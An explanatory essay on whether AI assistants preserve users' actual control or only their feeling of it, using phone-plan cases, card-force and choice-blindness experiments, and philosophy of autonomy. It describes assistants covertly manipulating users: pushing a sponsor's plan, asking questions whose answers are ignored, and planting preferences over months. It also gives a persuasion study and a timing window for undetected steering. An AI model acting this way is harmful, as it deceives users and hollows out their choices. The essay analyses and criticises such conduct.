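# Should AI assistants preserve actual human control, or only the feeling of it?

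## The question and four test cases

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and, in its newer forms, also carries out tasks such as booking travel, sending email and buying things. To do this, it has to choose which facts to mention, which options to show, and how to order and word them. These choices can change what a person believes, wants or chooses, even while the person feels entirely in charge. People disagree about whether that is acceptable. If someone feels in control and the result is good, it isn't obvious what is missing.

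Suppose a user asks her assistant to help her pick a phone plan and has given it permission to sign her up. In each of the four cases below, she ends up with plan B.

- *Open advice.* The assistant recommends plan B and gives its reasons: B covers the data she uses and costs less than what she pays now. She reads the reasons, agrees, and takes B.
- *Silent ordering.* The assistant lists five plans with B at the top, because it rates B best for her. It doesn't explain the order, though it would if she asked. She takes B.
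- *Hidden sponsor.* B's provider pays for each new customer. The assistant talks her into B and says nothing about the payment.
- *Empty choice.* The assistant asks whether she cares more about a low bill or about plenty of data. If she answers "a low bill", it signs her up for B. If she answers "plenty of data", it also signs her up for B. B is in fact the best plan for her.

We also stipulate that she feels equally in control in all four versions, so if one is worse than another, a difference in that feeling can't be the reason.

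Hidden sponsor and empty choice are hard to compare because they go wrong in opposite ways, if empty choice goes wrong at all. In hidden sponsor, the motive is bad, and B may or may not suit her, since the payment determined which plan the assistant would push. But she would have got plan C if she had insisted on it. In empty choice, the result is good, but she would have got B whatever she answered. She could have closed the app in every version, so that option doesn't distinguish the cases.

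Magicians have long offered empty choices in card tricks. *The Magician's Choice* (Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn) tested one such trick on volunteers. The magician lays out four cards and asks a spectator to touch two. If the card the magician wants is among them, those two stay on the table; if it isn't, the magician takes them away. The magician then does the same with the remaining two cards. The spectator touches whichever cards she likes each time, but always ends up with the card the magician had in mind. In *Would you be impressed*, Siskind, Nichols and Gomez (2024) built a milder form of this into the conversation of a small robot called Haru. Haru asks for the user's favourite food, approves of any answer, and moves on to the next scripted question. The designers hoped users would believe they had more control of the conversation than they did.

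### What the words mean

*Felt control* is a person's experience of being the one who decides or causes an outcome. Psychologists study most of it under the name "sense of agency". In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) separate the background feeling of "I did that", which comes with the action itself, from the person's later judgement about whether she caused what happened. Felt control also includes the feeling of having chosen freely.

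A person has *actual control* over an outcome when it depends on what she wants and decides, and would have been different had she decided otherwise. People can feel in control without having actual control. For example, Didion and colleagues cite earlier work in which gamblers bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same whoever starts it.

The definition mentions both what she wants and what she decides, and an outcome that depends on one usually depends on the other. In empty choice, the outcome depends on her needs, because an assistant that looks for the best plan would have signed her up for a different one if her needs had been different. But it doesn't depend on her decision, so the case counts as one without actual control. Hidden sponsor is nearly the reverse, since her decision settles the outcome but her needs played no part in what the assistant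 urged her to choose. Anyone who thinks control only requires the outcome to follow her needs will find empty choice harmless.

*Steering* is influence aimed at moving a person toward a particular belief, wish or choice. The term implies no blame, and all four versions involve steering, including open advice. Steering is *covert* when the person doesn't know that it is happening, what it aims at, or how it works, and whoever is steering doesn't intend her to notice. In hidden sponsor, she knows that the assistant favours B, but not the purpose of its advice. In empty choice, she doesn't know how the question works. Silent ordering is harder to classify, because she could find out everything by asking one question.

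*Choice architecture* is how options are presented to a person: their order, their wording, and which one takes effect if she does nothing (the default). A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or significantly changing their costs. The term comes from a 2008 book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommended that governments use nudges. *The ethics of nudging* (Schmidt and Engelen, 2020) gives the stock examples: a cafeteria that puts apples at eye level, or a country that counts everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out.

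Silent ordering is a nudge, like the arrangement of food in a cafeteria. Open advice isn't a nudge, at least as Schmidt and Engelen use the word, because they don't count merely giving people reasons or information. Empty choice isn't one either, because a nudge leaves the other options available, and here they are shown but not really available. Hidden sponsor works mostly through conversation, and whether it counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers still dispute.

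### Three rival answers

The most permissive answer is that feeling in control is enough if the results are good. On this view, the user in empty choice has no grounds for complaint. She has the right plan and enjoyed choosing it, and a loss that she never experiences and that leaves her no worse off is a strange sort of loss. Hidden sponsor is wrong only if B, the plan that pays, is bad for her or more expensive than she needed.

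Part of the appeal is that some steering looks unavoidable. Sunstein (2015) argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* that it is pointless to object to choice architecture as such, because there is always some; even the weather influences what people choose. A list of phone plans has to start with one of them, and it might as well be the one that suits her. This is a good defence of silent ordering, but not of empty choice, since nothing forces an assistant to ask a question whose answer it will ignore. Even for lists, the defence is incomplete. Schmidt and Engelen, who are generally sympathetic to nudging, point out that worries about manipulation and abuse of power apply to arrangements designed to influence people, but not to accidental ones.

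On a stricter view, actual control matters in itself. This view draws on what Schmidt and Engelen call volitional autonomy, the idea that a person's actions should reflect desires and ends that are truly her own. They also quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who would rather "be made a better chooser" than have someone exploit his thoughtlessness, even for his own benefit. If this view is right, the user loses something in empty choice even though B is the best plan and she will never find out.

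This answer has two difficulties. First, people hand over control all the time, to doctors, travel agents and whoever does the household shopping, and they don't seem worse off for it. The natural reply is that they know they are handing it over, and the user in empty choice doesn't. The second difficulty, which seems to me at least as hard to resolve, is that hidden sponsor leaves the user more control than empty choice does, yet many people would probably call hidden sponsor worse. Someone who holds the stricter answer has to say either that control isn't the only thing that matters, or that concealing the payment damages her control in a way that the simple test (would she have got C if she had insisted?) misses.

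An intermediate answer is that actual control matters only as a safeguard. Assistants misjudge what people need, and the companies behind them have their own interests. A user whose decisions really count can catch the error or refuse the bad deal. Schmidt and Engelen mention a related worry that nudgers may struggle to identify people's ends reliably. On the safeguard view, the empty choice did no harm this time, but an assistant that works this way would sign her up for B even if B were a mistake, and her answer wouldn't stop it.

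The safeguard view and the stricter one disagree about a hypothetical assistant that is always right about what suits its user and that nobody can bribe. If control is only a safeguard, the user could give it up to this assistant, knowingly or not, and lose nothing. The stricter view holds that she would still lose something, because control matters in itself. The safeguard view also depends more on evidence, because it ties how much control is worth keeping to how often assistants are wrong and whom they serve when they are.

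### Why assistants sharpen an old question

Shopkeepers and governments steered people long before computers did, and most of the arguments above are older than chatbots. Sunstein insists that how strong an ethical objection is depends on the specific form of steering, and an assistant combines several forms that used to be separate.

An AI assistant can influence people's choices through conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, with a random fifth of the catalogue secretly marked as sponsored. One group used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. This resembles the silent ordering case, except that the books were ranked by sponsorship instead of suitability. In this group, 26.8% picked a sponsored book, compared with about 20% expected by chance.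 Another group used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose sponsored books, which matches the hidden sponsor case almost exactly. In that group, 61.2% picked a sponsored book, and only 22.3% reported noticing any bias.

Nearly four in ten of the people in the persuasion group still chose an unsponsored book, so they hadn't lost all control. Defenders of nudging often argue that nudges are weak. In Schmidt and Engelen's example, a cafeteria would count a 10% rise in apple consumption as a success, even though most customers ignore the apples. That defense applies to the chatbot that only put some books first, but much less to the one that tried to persuade people.

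An assistant also remembers each person and adapts to her, whereas the cafeteria sets out the same apples for everybody. OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes the company's personal agents, called dots, as assistants that "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks. An assistant that has learned that she always takes the middle option, or hates to haggle, could arrange the plans for her alone. Memory can also limit her control if something she said months ago still shapes what the assistant does today. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) asks whether users can revise an earlier direction. It also argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has produced "does not by itself establish control" over the action it carries out, which applies to all four phone plans.

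Increasingly, the assistant also acts. OpenAI's list of everyday jobs for dots includes catching an unexpected increase in the user's internet bill and looking for a better deal, which is the phone-plan case without the user's request. For now, spending money still requires her approval. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan are getting a feature called Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them. But the user in the hidden sponsor case approves her purchase too. Her approval shows that she agreed to what the assistant chose to show her. Assistants that do their work well create a further problem, because a user with no worries will presumably check less. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, compare AI assistants with human personal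 assistants, noting that a sloppy one needs constant checking, while a good one takes the worry away.

The money at stake in the hidden sponsor case is no longer hypothetical either. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up the company's Muse agent within a month and a half. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Meta plans to give most people Muse for free and collect a fee, which it expects businesses to pay, on the transactions Muse helps bring about. In *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, Osmonbekov (2026) notes that delegated shopping gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find. Meta's plan differs from the hidden sponsor case because Meta announced it publicly, and because a flat fee on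 every sale would give Meta a reason to want her to buy a phone plan but no reason to favour B. Fees that varied by seller would give it that reason too.

Companies may also have a reason to cultivate felt control for its own sake. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google's Jigsaw unit, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many said that AI had made them more able to run their own lives, which is a broader feeling than control over a single choice. They kept using it even after serious failures. One business owner stayed with her chatbot after it repeatedly promised an investor presentation, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. Beacock and colleagues warn that such gains in perceived agency may not lead to material effects or lasting capacity. If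 people stay because they feel more capable, a company that watches only its usage figures can detect that feeling but can't tell whether users have actual control.

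## The feeling of control, and experiments in which it is wrong

In all four phone-plan cases, the user feels equally in control. Experiments suggest that real people can also fail to notice when their answers make no difference. Psychologists have put people in situations very close to empty choice, often using magicians' tricks, and most of those people noticed nothing.

### Where the feeling comes from

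Part of the feeling of control comes from prediction. When someone decides to raise her arm, her brain sends a command to the muscles. According to the comparator model, the standard account, the brain also uses a copy of the command to predict what she will see and feel, then compares the prediction with what reaches her senses. If the two match, she feels that she raised the arm. If the arm moves late or goes somewhere else, the feeling weakens. The same goes for effects outside the body, such as a lamp coming on when she flips a switch.

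The comparison is harder to make during a long task like driving, where feedback arrives continuously. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, argue that people then rely on a rougher inference, that they must be in control if things are going well. They had 17 students use two keys to steer a moving dot, which responded after a delay, into a square. On half of the trials, whenever the dot was already heading roughly the right way, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned it away from the square. This help made no difference when the delay was a tenth of a second, but with longer delays the students reached the square sooner and rated their control higher than when the computer carried out every command.

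These students may not have been wrong, since they wanted the dot in the square and it got there faster. But the program could help only because it had the goal built in. If a student had changed her mind and tried to steer away from the square, many of her key presses would have done nothing.

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, had already given inference a much larger role. They proposed that people feel they have willed an action when they interpret one of their own thoughts as its cause. The thought has to come shortly before the action and fit it, and nothing else can look like the cause. They imagine someone in a park on a windless day who finds that a particular branch moves each time she thinks it is about to. She would start to feel that she was moving it, but not if the branch moved before she thought of it, or if she saw a lumberjack shaking it. They think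 we are in much the same position with our own arms and legs. They guess that the thought has to come within a few seconds of the action, or half a minute at most, so someone who plans an act days ahead and then does it without thinking of it again won't feel that she willed it.

More recent models combine the two accounts. The review *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) describes the feeling of control as the product of many cues weighed together, including motor commands, intentions, expectations and what the person sees. Some of these cues are private, but other people can supply or hide the rest. In empty choice, the assistant's question gets the user thinking about what she wants just before she sees a plan that suits her, and the assistant doesn't mention what actually selected the plan. On Wegner and Wheatley's theory, these are close to the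 conditions that would make her feel she had selected it.

### Ratings and temporal binding

The simplest way to measure felt control is to ask people to rate it, usually from 0 to 100. The main alternative is to measure *temporal binding*. In the classic version, a person watches a rotating clock hand and presses a key, which causes a tone a quarter of a second later. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the key, or when she heard the tone. People place the key press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the two seem closer together. This doesn't happen when something else moves the person's finger. Many psychologists therefore took binding as a sign of felt control that doesn't depend on people's own ratings.

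Binding is a disputed sign of the feeling of control. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, use it but acknowledge that other researchers have found it where one event merely causes another and nobody acts intentionally. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, adds that predictability and attention may also produce it, and that it often fails to correlate with people's ratings of control. Binding also works only for effects that follow an action almost at once, so it couldn't be used to find out how much control a user feels she has over her phone contract.

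Both measures usually concern whether a person caused something. Kong distinguishes this from the experiences of controlling one's own body and making one's own decision. Researchers have rarely measured the last of these separately, which Kong considers a serious gap now that generative AI can influence people while they are still deciding.

In the phone plan examples, asking the user "How much did you cause this result?" could reveal her mistake in the "empty choice" case. In the "hidden sponsor" case, she could give a high rating and be correct, because any mistake she makes there is about how she came to agree.

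### Feeling like the cause

Wegner and Wheatley tested their theory with a computer cursor, in an experiment that Shepherd describes. Two people rested their hands on a board on top of a computer mouse and together moved the cursor around a screen full of objects. One of them secretly worked for the experimenters. Through headphones, the real participant heard music that signaled when to stop the cursor, and words that she believed were random distractions. Some words named objects on the screen. After each stop, she rated it from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

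When the accomplice let the participant stop the cursor as she liked, the average rating was 56. When the accomplice influenced where it stopped, the rating depended on when the participant heard the object's name. It averaged 44 if she heard the name 30 seconds before the stop, and 60 if she heard it five seconds before. Hearing the name just before the stop therefore made stops that someone else had influenced feel at least as intended as the participant's own. But all of these ratings are near the middle of the scale, and because both people had their hands on the board, it wasn't unreasonable for a participant to think she had helped to stop the cursor.

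Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004), in *Vicarious Agency*, removed the shared movement. A participant in a smock stood in front of a mirror with her arms hidden at her sides. A second person stood behind her and reached through the sleeves, so that this person's gloved hands appeared where hers should have been. The hands followed 26 recorded instructions, such as waving hello or giving the OK sign. Sixteen participants heard each instruction as the hands carried it out, and 17 heard nothing. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who heard the instructions rated their control over the hands at 3.00 on average, and the others at 2.05. In another experiment, hearing the instructions after the movements didn't have this effect, which fits the idea that the thought has to come first.

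The one-point difference is real but small, and 3.00 is still below the midpoint of the scale. These participants knew that the hands belonged to someone else, and they felt slightly more control without believing that they had any.

Magic tricks can also produce this belief. Magicians call it *forcing* when they make a spectator end up with a particular card. In some forces, the spectator chooses freely, but her choice doesn't affect which card she gets. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, studied one of these, the criss-cross force. The spectator cuts the deck into two piles wherever she likes. The magician lays the bottom pile crosswise on the top pile, chats for a moment, then lifts off the upper pile and tells her to take the top card of the pile underneath. She thinks it is the card she cut to, but it was on top of the deck from the start. If the magician stacks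 the piles the other way round, she gets the card she cut to.

Pailhès and Kuhn gave 30 people the forced card and another 30 the card they had cut to. The average control rating across both groups was 47 out of 100, and the groups didn't differ. (The data were about 3.8 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one, which is moderate evidence.) Only two of the 30 people with a forced card realised that their cut hadn't mattered. In a second experiment, dropping the distracting conversation for some participants didn't help them see through the trick. In a third, Pailhès and Kuhn numbered the backs of the cards so that anyone could have followed the top card through the whole procedure, but only five of 30 people saw through the criss-cross force.

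However, the equal ratings are weaker evidence that people misjudge their control than they seem. Participants who got the card they had cut to couldn't see the cards when they cut, so their action affected the result but they couldn't aim for a particular card. Neither group had much actual control, so middling ratings from both were roughly accurate. Some participants explained their low ratings in this way, saying that they couldn't see the card's face or that the experimenter had told them which card to take.

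The equivoque force, the "touch two cards" trick that closely resembles empty choice, gives a better test because it also works with things people care about. In their last experiment, Pailhès and colleagues put four slips of paper on a café table, marked Sydney, Bali, Paris and Mykonos. They asked 84 people to touch two slips and then one, and everybody ended up with Paris. For 40 of them, the experimenter kept or removed the touched slips as needed to leave Paris. The experimenter told the other 44 at the start that they would get Paris, then asked them to touch slips anyway. The tricked group rated the impact of their choices on the final destination at 62 out of 100, while the group that knew rated it at 44. The tricked group also felt freer to touch the slips they wanted, with a rating of 87 compared with 76. That higher rating isn't an illusion, since they could touch any slips they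 liked.

The 44 is odd, because these people had heard that they would get Paris whatever they did, and they still rated their impact at almost half of the maximum. Eleven of them had forgotten the announcement, and they believed more strongly than the average person in the trick group that they had chosen Paris. A middling rating therefore means little by itself, and the evidence is the 18-point gap between the groups. The experiment also had no group that made a real choice, so it can't show whether an empty choice feels as good as a real one.

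Two earlier experiments used the same trick with playing cards instead of cities. The impact ratings were 53 and 54, and nobody worked out the trick. In one of these experiments, Pailhès and colleagues performed it three times in a row on each of 50 people. Ratings of impact stayed about the same. Ratings of freedom fell, although people were as free to touch the cards the third time as the first. Perhaps they sensed that something was wrong but couldn't say what. If a user had the same vague sense about an assistant's empty questions, that apparently wouldn't be enough for her to realize that her answers changed nothing.

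In *choice blindness*, people make a real choice and then accept the opposite result as their own. Pailhès and Kuhn describe the original study, published by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in 2005. The experimenters showed people photographs of two women's faces, asked which they preferred, and then secretly swapped the two. Most people did not notice. When asked why they had chosen the face now in front of them, they gave elaborate reasons, some based on features of the face they had rejected. Later experiments by the same group found similar effects with consumer products and political attitudes.

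Choice blindness can also change what people want afterwards. Pailhès and colleagues report that, in work by Johansson's group, people who had accepted a swapped face tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. But people who got Paris through the equivoque trick didn't like Paris any more than people who were assigned it. Pailhès and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Johansson's participants had to justify their supposed choice, while their own participants didn't. An assistant that asked "What made you go for plan B?" would ask for the same kind of justification.

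### Feeling free while someone steers

Other card forces work more like hidden sponsor: the magician influences which card the spectator picks, but she could pick another.

In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (2013), Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues recruited 31 strangers in a shopping mall, and a professional magician performed for each of them separately. In one trick, the magician flicked through the deck in front of the spectator, let one card show for slightly longer, and asked her to pick a card in her mind. In another, he moved the deck so that a particular card reached her fingers just as she took one. 14 of the spectators (45%) picked the intended card in the first trick, and 17 (54%) did in the second. When a trick failed, the magician used sleight of hand to produce the card the spectator had picked, so he seemed to succeed either way.

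After each trick, the magician asked the spectator how free her choice had felt. Shalom and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 (entirely free) to 1 (entirely forced). The average was 0.14 when the force had worked and 0.11 when it hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Spectators gave much the same rating, 0.09, when they named any card they liked. This is good evidence that people don't notice large differences in how strongly someone is influencing their choices. With 31 people, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The answers were probably also less reliable because the magician asked about manipulation himself, during his act.

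In the laboratory version, which gave people more of a chance to notice the forcing, twenty volunteers watched videos of a magician flicking through a deck and picked a card each time. They chose the card shown for longest on 21% of trials and the last card on 15%, when chance would give about 2% for each. On average they rated themselves as more forced when they picked one of these cards, so they noticed something. Shalom and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated forced picks from other picks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and got averages of 0.61 and 0.62. This means that if we compared one forced and one unforced pick by the same person, the forced one would have the higher rating about six times in ten.

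Five of the 20 volunteers did little better than guessing, while seven could detect the effects of both a card's timing and its position. Differences in display time below 120 milliseconds didn't affect what people picked. Above 200 milliseconds, a card became very likely to be picked, but people noticed the influence. Between those limits, showing a card for longer made it up to ten times more likely to be picked without making the choice feel any less free. Anyone who wanted to steer people without weakening their feeling of control would aim for that middle range.

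Steering someone's choice can take no skill. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, laid four cards face down in a row and asked people to push one forward. Of 100 people, 55 pushed the third card from their left, which is the easiest to reach with the right hand. Those 55 felt as free as the others, and they underestimated how many people would pick the same card. Pailhès and Kuhn instead told half of the participants to "choose a card" and then push it. Among people who used their right hand, those who heard the word "choose" took the third card less often. So people resisted the influence more easily when they thought of themselves as making a decision, even though they didn't know they were being influenced.

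People may not notice an even cruder influence on their choices. Wegner and Wheatley cite a 1992 study in which people chose whether to move their left or right index finger while researchers used a magnetic field to stimulate the part of the brain that controls movement. The stimulation made people favour the finger on the side of the body opposite the stimulated side of the brain, but they still felt that they were choosing. Wegner and Wheatley caution that the study didn't report in detail how the researchers assessed this feeling.

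In most of these experiments, people kept actual control in the sense that they could have done something else, and many did. The flicking trick failed on more than half of the spectators in the mall, for example. But people lacked an accurate idea of why they chose as they did.

### Feeling less control than one has

People also underestimate their control. Pailhès and Kuhn recount how Michael Faraday investigated table-turning in 1853. At Victorian séances, people put their hands on a table and it seemed to move by itself. Faraday showed that they were pushing it without feeling that they were. Wegner and Wheatley describe a patient with alien hand syndrome whose left hand grabbed at nearby objects and picked at her clothes. She agreed that the hand was hers but talked about it as if it had a will of its own.

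Le and colleagues' experiment is closer to working with an assistant. Online participants watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if they waited too long and the circle turned red. Sometimes they played alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a smiling emoji that they believed was an artificial partner who could also stop the circle. Bobby was really a simple program that could step in on 30% of the rounds, and only when the circle was already large. After each round, participants rated their control from 1 to 100. They also estimated the time between the tone that marked the stop and the circle's change of colour by holding down the space bar for that long; a shorter estimate meant stronger binding.

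Le and colleagues compared only the rounds in which the participant had stopped the circle herself. When people played with Bobby, their average control rating fell from 69 to 63 in the first experiment, which had 123 people, and from 72 to 62 in the second, which had 102. When Bobby could only watch, the rating hardly changed. As measured by binding, however, people felt more in control with Bobby. In the first experiment, their estimates averaged 98% of the true interval when they played alone and 91% when they played with Bobby, and in the second, 89% and 84%.

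Le and colleagues think the two measures reflect different things. Ratings reflect a conscious judgement about who was responsible, and the presence of another possible actor makes that judgement less clear. Binding reflects a more automatic link between an action and its effect. It might be stronger with Bobby because people could have left the job to him, which made pressing the key more of a choice. This is plausible, but only the fall in ratings is well supported. The support for stronger binding only just reaches the conventional threshold when both experiments are combined, and in the second experiment binding was not clearly stronger when Bobby could act than when he only watched.

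People who felt a little less in control when Bobby could act may have been right. Although participants could stop the circle at will in both conditions, as Le and colleagues point out, less depended on their decision when Bobby was there, since he might have stopped it anyway. The séance is a clearer case of people having control without feeling it.

The contrast with the moving-dot experiment raises doubt about using felt control to measure whether an assistant respects its users. People's ratings of their control rose when Wen and colleagues gave them hidden help, but fell when Le and colleagues gave them a partner they knew about. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, and hidden help raised ratings only where it also improved performance. But if the pattern holds for assistants, a company that designed its product to maximise users' sense of control would have a reason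 to hide what the assistant does from them.

### How far this carries over to real decisions

Hardly anyone in these experiments had more at stake than a playing card, an imaginary trip to Paris or a few points. Some of Pailhès and colleagues' participants said they rated their impact low because the choice had no stakes. People choosing a mortgage would probably pay closer attention, and the effect of the single word "choose" suggests that attention helps. Most samples were also small, and many participants were students or people on a university campus. But those at the café tables knew that the study involved magic tricks, which should have made them more suspicious than the average customer.

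A more general objection is that, even if all these experiments are sound, they show only that the feeling of control can go wrong in conditions designed to make it go wrong. Shepherd compares this with vision, where psychologists can produce many illusions without anyone concluding that we can't trust our eyes. Shepherd thinks the feeling of acting exists to help people notice and correct large errors, and that it has to be fairly accurate most of the time to do so. Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, doubts that the feeling would count as an illusion even if Wegner's theory of it were correct. Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, argues that Wegner never meant to deny that intentions cause actions, only to show that the feeling of agency isn't a completely reliable guide to what caused them.

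Shepherd's comparison seems right for raising an arm or switching on a lamp, but it is less reassuring about assistants. Our eyes are reliable because the ordinary world isn't arranged to fool them, and they do much worse when a skilled painter fakes a doorway. Similarly, a user's feeling of control might be reliable with most tools but fail with one whose designers choose what she sees, in what order, and what she never hears about. How often it fails would depend mainly on the designers. The experiments show that very little is needed to make the feeling wrong, but they don't measure how often real designers do this.

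Shepherd is more worried about evidence of influences that people don't notice at all. In one experiment, students sat alone in a room and heard what sounded like someone having a seizure over the intercom. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went to help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought five others were listening. Shepherd thinks that findings like this may force us to revise our ordinary picture of free action, in which people act on reasons they are aware of. The comparison with vision doesn't resolve this worry, because the students who stayed in their seats may have been right that they decided to stay, without knowing how much their belief that others were listening influenced the decision.

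## What actual control consists of

The students who stayed in their seats during the apparent seizure had actual control in one sense, because they could have gone to help if they had decided to. But control seems incomplete when a person doesn't know what led to her decision. Philosophers have proposed adding two conditions, that her decision should respond to reasons and that the aims behind it should be her own.

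### Dependence and the unused override

As defined so far, a person has actual control over an outcome when a different decision by them would have changed it. This has to be judged separately for each aspect of the outcome. The user in the empty choice case could have closed the app, so she controls whether she gets a phone plan, but not which one. An assistant could give her dozens of choices that make a real difference and still make the one she cares about itself.

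Harry Frankfurt's 1969 article *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* describes a case in which dependence seems irrelevant. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal himself. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, ready to intervene if Jones is going to decide otherwise. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones would have done it in any case, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

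An assistant can act as Black does. Suppose it asks the user whether she cares more about a low bill or plenty of data, and she says "a low bill". It searches for the plan that best fits that answer, finds B, and signs her up. If she had said "plenty of data", a hidden rule would have discarded her answer and given her B anyway. The assistant used her answer to choose B, whereas in empty choice it never used her answer. But in both cases she would get B whatever she said, so dependence doesn't distinguish them.

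In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a learner steering right in a car with dual controls. The instructor lets her steer, but would have turned the car right himself if she had tried to go anywhere else. On their account, she guides the car even though she can't make it go another way. Guidance requires the process that produced her action to respond to reasons. To check this, we set the instructor aside and ask what the same process would have done if the reasons had been different. It has to recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and in at least one case a good enough reason to act differently would have to lead her to do so.

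The user with the unused override passes this test, and the user in empty choice fails it, because her answer plays no part in selecting the plan. Hidden sponsor is harder, because the verdict depends on what counts as "the process". If it is only her own thinking, she passes, because she weighed the arguments and would have rejected a ridiculous price. If it includes the assistant, she fails, because the assistant would have argued for plan B even if plan C had suited her better. The wider reading seems right for advice, since the point of taking advice is to have someone else gather the reasons. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random in their e-book experiment, so nothing about the reader could have changed which books the chatbot promoted.

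Frankfurt, Fischer and Ravizza were mainly asking who is responsible for something already done. A user also wants to know what she can still bring about, so the override matters to her even if nobody uses it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures a person's power by the value she can guarantee herself whatever an adviser says. On this measure, the adviser's ability to interfere reduces her power, "exercised or not". Oberman takes this idea from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree if she lives at someone else's mercy, even a kind person's. This view is more useful for an assistant because the hidden rule will still be there next year, when she may want more data. Responsiveness is therefore better treated as an additional requirement than as a replacement for dependence.

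### Aims that someone else has planted

A user can seem to have lost some control even when the outcome depends on her decision and her decision responds to reasons. Suppose an assistant chats with her every day, and the provider of plan B pays it for new customers. Over several months, it praises thrift and makes small jokes about people who pay for data they never use. She used to care most about data, but now she cares most about a low bill. The assistant then describes plans A and B accurately, asks which she wants, and follows her choice, which is B. In this case, which we can call *planted wish*, the outcome depends on her decision, and her decision responds to reasons, since she would have turned B down if it had cost more than A.

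In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt argues that whether a person's will is their own depends on their desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, so he acts against his own will when he takes it. By this test, the will of the user in the planted wish case is her own, because she likes being thrifty. But an assistant that can plant a wish can presumably also plant approval of it.

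Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), also relies on a person's capacity to reflect on her desires, but requires that nothing has subverted the reflection itself. This gives the right answer about the planted wish, but only if we already know which influences subvert reflection and which improve it. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) looks at how the desire came about. Roughly, a desire is her own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her reflection must also be reasonably clear-headed and free of anything that stops her from examining herself. The user would probably have resisted if she had watched the jokes pile up and known who was paying for them. If a thrifty friend had changed her mind by example, she might have been grateful.

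*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy along similar lines. A person needs competences such as planning and self-control, and her values must be authentic, as opposed to "distorted or illegitimately influenced from outside". The second condition depends largely on which influences count as illegitimate, and Christman's test doesn't entirely settle that, since people also resist influences that would do them good.

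The three conditions come apart across the cases:

| Case | Does the plan depend on her decision? | Does the process respond to reasons? | Are her aims her own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silent ordering | Yes | Yes, but perhaps only through the assistant's ranking | Yes |
| Hidden sponsor | Yes | Not if the process includes the assistant | Yes, though her beliefs about B may be wrong |
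| Empty choice | No | To her needs, but not through her decision | Yes |
| Unused override | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planted wish | Yes | Yes, given what she now wants | Doubtful |

### Control measured in bits

Researchers in robotics and AI have tried to quantify control. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) introduces it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because having it increases what they can do.

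The measure treats a person's actions as signals and the world as a noisy line that carries them to outcomes. Her empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that her actions can carry to what happens next. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In symbols, with A for her action and O for the outcome:

Empowerment = the maximum, over all p(A), of H(O) − H(O | A)

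H(O) is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome, and H(O | A) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer learns what she did. The maximum is taken over every possible p(A), meaning every way of mixing her actions. The measure therefore concerns influence she could have, whether or not she uses it, as Salge and colleagues stress. In the original version she must also be able to perceive the result, so a user who could never find out which plan she was on would score zero.

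Suppose there are two plans, A and B, and the assistant always does as the user says. An observer who thinks the plans equally likely starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which one the assistant will carry out. Hearing the user's choice removes that uncertainty, so the user's empowerment is 1 bit. In empty choice, the user gets B whatever she chooses, so there is no uncertainty to remove and her empowerment is 0. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the general condition that the capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state.

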